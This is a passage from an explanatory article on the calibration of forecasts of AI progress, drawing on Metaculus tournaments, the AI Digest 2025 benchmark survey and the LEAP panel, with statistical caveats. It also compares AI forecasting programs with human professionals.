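31, 44, 58, 66, 73, 81, 87, 92, 96, 99.

The average is 72.7, compared with the 50 expected from a calibrated forecaster. For n independent questions, the standard error of a calibrated forecaster's average is 100/√(12n), or 9.1 points for ten questions. The gap of 22.7 points is about 2.5 standard errors, and a gap that large would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

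The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* checks for any departure from an even spread. It measures the largest gap between the share of outcomes below a percentile and the share expected under an even spread. In the example, only two of the ten outcomes are below the 58th percentile, so the gap there is 58% − 20% = 38 points. With ten questions, the gap would have to exceed about 41 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test misses a bias that the simple average detects.

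Opposite biases can also cancel when questions are combined. Suppose that in one group of questions, outcomes become steadily more common from the bottom percentile of the forecasts to the top, with an average percentile of 67. In a second group of equal size, they become steadily less common, with an average of 33. The combined outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles, although the forecasts are biased in both groups.

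### The AI Progress tournament

Something similar happened in a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He used the Metaculus Prediction, the platform's former weighted aggregate, at each question's close. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant more progress than forecasters had expected.

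The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant bias in the 69 questions together. But the averages in his data differ greatly between categories:

| Category | Questions | Average percentile of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 |
| Numbers of AI papers | 17 | 23 |

Prieto concluded that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that.

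About half of the benchmark outcomes were in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, twice as many as good calibration would produce. The benchmarks covered tasks such as recognising images, answering questions about a text and playing an Atari game, but not mathematics, so the MATH forecasts of 2021 and 2022 seem to fit a wider pattern from those years.

However, the errors on the tournament's benchmarks were often small. For an object-detection test in June 2021, the median forecast was 57.4 and the result was 58.7, yet that result fell at the 97th percentile. Forecasters had expected almost no change from the existing record, and a new paper beat it about a month after the question closed. Percentiles measure how surprising an outcome was given the forecaster's stated uncertainty, not how large the error was. Hypermind's contestants made a much more serious error on the 2022 MATH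 score, which they missed by 38 points.

The overestimates of computing power and publications may not reveal much about AI. The two worst forecasts of computing power were about graphics cards, whose prices rose sharply because of pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Prieto also notes that the supercomputers in some questions mostly run simulations unrelated to AI, and that conference schedules may affect how many papers appear in a given six-month period.

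The forecasts were not very informative overall. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. A score of 0.70 means the forecasts typically put about 1.6 times as much probability density on the right answer as a flat distribution would, and a score of 2.17 means 4.5 times. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for Metaculus and probably made them harder.

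About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution. A Metaculus researcher pointed out in the discussion under *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that this is not as bad as it sounds. Someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice beats a flat forecast only two times in three. The flat forecast does better when the total is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12, because it gives those totals a higher probability than they really have.

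### Do other analyses agree?

Metaculus (2023) published an analysis of its AI record on 30 May, two months before Prieto's. It covered 152 resolved questions but tested how accurate the forecasts were, not whether they were too high or too low, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his finding. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. In a Metaculus simulation, even a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were close to toss-ups.

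For the 88 numeric questions, Metaculus used the *continuous ranked probability score*, which treats each forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible threshold, and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat distribution. A Metaculus researcher said the worst of these forecasts were overconfident.

An earlier study, Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), found weak evidence of the opposite bias. It used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur, the community expected about 17.5 to happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%.

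On the 16 numeric questions in the same study, eight outcomes suggested faster progress than expected and eight suggested slower progress. But only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have two or fewer outcomes there about 0.2% of the time, so these forecasts were much too narrow. Dillon and Prieto may both be right, since they studied different mixtures of questions and the forecasts in Prieto's study err in different directions depending on the category.

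When asked whether the benchmark bias was real or a statistical artefact, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He expected that forecasters had already learned from this, as he had. Metaculus then opened a question about the average percentile of future benchmark outcomes and warned that the community might overreact to his post and overestimate progress. The analyses Metaculus published in May 2026 covered AI forecasting programs and did not address whether this bias had persisted.

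### Benchmarks in 2025

A more recent test is AI Digest's survey for 2025, which covered FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. The table, based on figures from Epoch AI, also gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result.

| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
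|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of human experts. The organisers raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after the analysis appeared, so the last figure in that row probably refers to the old result.)

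The forecasts were too low by 20 points on Cybench and 12.6 on OSWorld, too high by 7 on SWE-bench Verified, and nearly right on RE-Bench. At most, this is a milder version of the earlier bias. Some respondents had expected companies not to report high Cybench scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. The RE-Bench forecast was close partly by luck, since the result came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and better models may not have been tested. OSWorld's tasks also changed substantially in July 2025.

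Outside the benchmarks, the survey's errors went in both directions. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This fits an idea that Prieto had considered, with reservations, that attention to AI lags behind its benchmark scores. Revenue does not fit this idea, because respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Cotra's revenue forecast was also much too low, as she acknowledges in her review on Planned Obsolescence.

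The LEAP panel's forecast for a programming benchmark looks more like the old pattern. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower on newer sets, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

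A reader commented that this score came from only 15 problems. When the survey took place, each of the leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three (20%). GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. A forecaster who had checked which problems at least one model could solve would have had good reason to forecast more than 14%.

### Fewer tests than questions

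The 32 benchmark questions in the Metaculus tournament covered only 13 benchmarks or indices, most of them at two or three dates. An average percentile at least as far from 50 as 63 would occur by chance about 1% of the time if all 32 outcomes were independent, but about 12% of the time if outcomes on the same benchmark always moved together.

Different benchmarks are related too, because one better model or training method can raise many scores at once. Suppose each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ. Then n questions are worth only

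n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating the average percentile. With ρ = 0.3, the 32 questions are worth about three, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than three and a half. The five benchmarks in the 2025 survey also share a year, so they can't separate a general bias from one unusually fast or slow year. More questions about the same period add much less information than questions about a new one.

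The choice of questions also affects calibration. Few people want a forecast for a test that AI has already mastered, so question writers pick benchmarks with low scores. Some of these are hard, but others, like MATH in 2021, have low scores partly because few people have tried them, and forecasters can easily fail to foresee rapid gains on them. Scores can also rise less than forecasters expect if a benchmark remains neglected. Dillon mentions questions where this happened, apparently because nobody had attempted the task.

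Questions that never resolve can distort the record in either direction. Of Dillon's 41 date questions, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the community expected, which on its own suggests that the community underestimated the pace of progress. But the community had also given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Taking the lowest probability in each band, it expected at least 5.75 of these to resolve, and only four did. The person who wrote many other AI questions told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he still hadn't.

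Changes by AI companies can also make questions impossible to resolve. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's persuasion risk from medium to high, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its risk framework, so the question had no answer. Metaculus similarly annulled its FrontierMath Tier 4 question after the problems changed.

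Even a few missing questions could shift the average. If the Metaculus tournament had included eight more benchmark questions whose outcomes averaged the 10th percentile, the overall average would have fallen from the 63rd percentile to the 52nd. There is no evidence that such a group existed, but 42 of the 111 questions had no clear answer by June 2023, some because their dates had not yet arrived.

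### Should forecasters aim higher?

The argument for correcting benchmark forecasts upward is that different groups made similar errors: Hypermind's contestants in 2022, the Metaculus tournament, both sides of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and, more recently, the LEAP panel. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

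One way to make the correction is to use the forecast percentiles at which past outcomes fell. Suppose outcomes follow the rising pattern described earlier, with an average percentile of 67, a little higher than in the Metaculus tournament. The chance that an outcome falls below a given percentile of the forecast is then the square of that percentile, written as a fraction. Only a quarter of outcomes fall below the stated median (0.5² = 0.25), and half fall below the 71st percentile (0.71² ≈ 0.5), which becomes the corrected median. For a bell-shaped forecast with a median of 60% and quartiles of 50% and 70%, the corrected median would be about 68%.

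This correction works only if the bias continues. If forecasters have already learned from their mistakes and the original forecast is calibrated, the corrected median will be too high 71% of the time. Forecasters have overestimated progress after seeing rapid gains. Metaculus's final forecast for MATH in June 2023 was too high after the sudden jump from Minerva, and its February 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was too high after the one from o3.

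A smaller correction seems safer. Replacing u² with u^1.5 would move the median in the example to about 65%. Forecasters can also raise their upper percentiles more than their median, to allow for another jump without assuming one. Correcting a forecast made just after a surprising result is especially risky, because other forecasters may already have adjusted too far.

### How AI forecasters compare

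Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs, usually language models with access to news searches, predict events in politics, business, science and other fields. It has also compared a team of the best programs with a team of its professional forecasters, using a score that is negative when the professionals do better. Metaculus reports that the programs scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in four matches between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025.

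By early 2026, the gap had almost closed. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament of 173 programs, held from 7 January to 15 April. On the 99 questions that both teams answered, the programs scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus treats this as a narrow win for the professionals that could be due to chance. The interval still allows for a modest human lead, so the result doesn't prove that the two are equal.

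The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the programs won many of theirs by larger margins. The programs did better on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though these groups of questions were small. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every program.

The ordinary Metaculus community is easier for AI to match than the professionals are. In May 2026, Metaculus described AI as close to the community's accuracy. A copy of Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* from 17 June seems to give the best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, a score of 19.5. The two higher scores, 22.4 and 36.0, are probably those of the community and the professionals, since the gap between 19.5 and 36.0 roughly matches the 16 points by which the best model trailed the professionals in May. The models near the top all date from 2025, so these scores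 are weak evidence of how accurate newer models are.

Stronger claims about AI forecasting often rest on *backtesting*, or asking a model about events that have already happened. Metaculus distrusts these claims because the model may have seen the outcome in training or may find it in search results that include pages published later. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem.

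Metaculus extended the trend for single models in a straight line and expected them to overtake its professional forecasters around June 2027. A similar calculation from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. People also use AI to improve their own forecasts, which could delay either date.

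These results cover all subjects together, so they don't show that AI is good at predicting AI progress. Metaculus advises its own programs to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible for most questions about politics or business, but on benchmark questions it favours the underestimate that Prieto found and could make the programs' forecasts worse.
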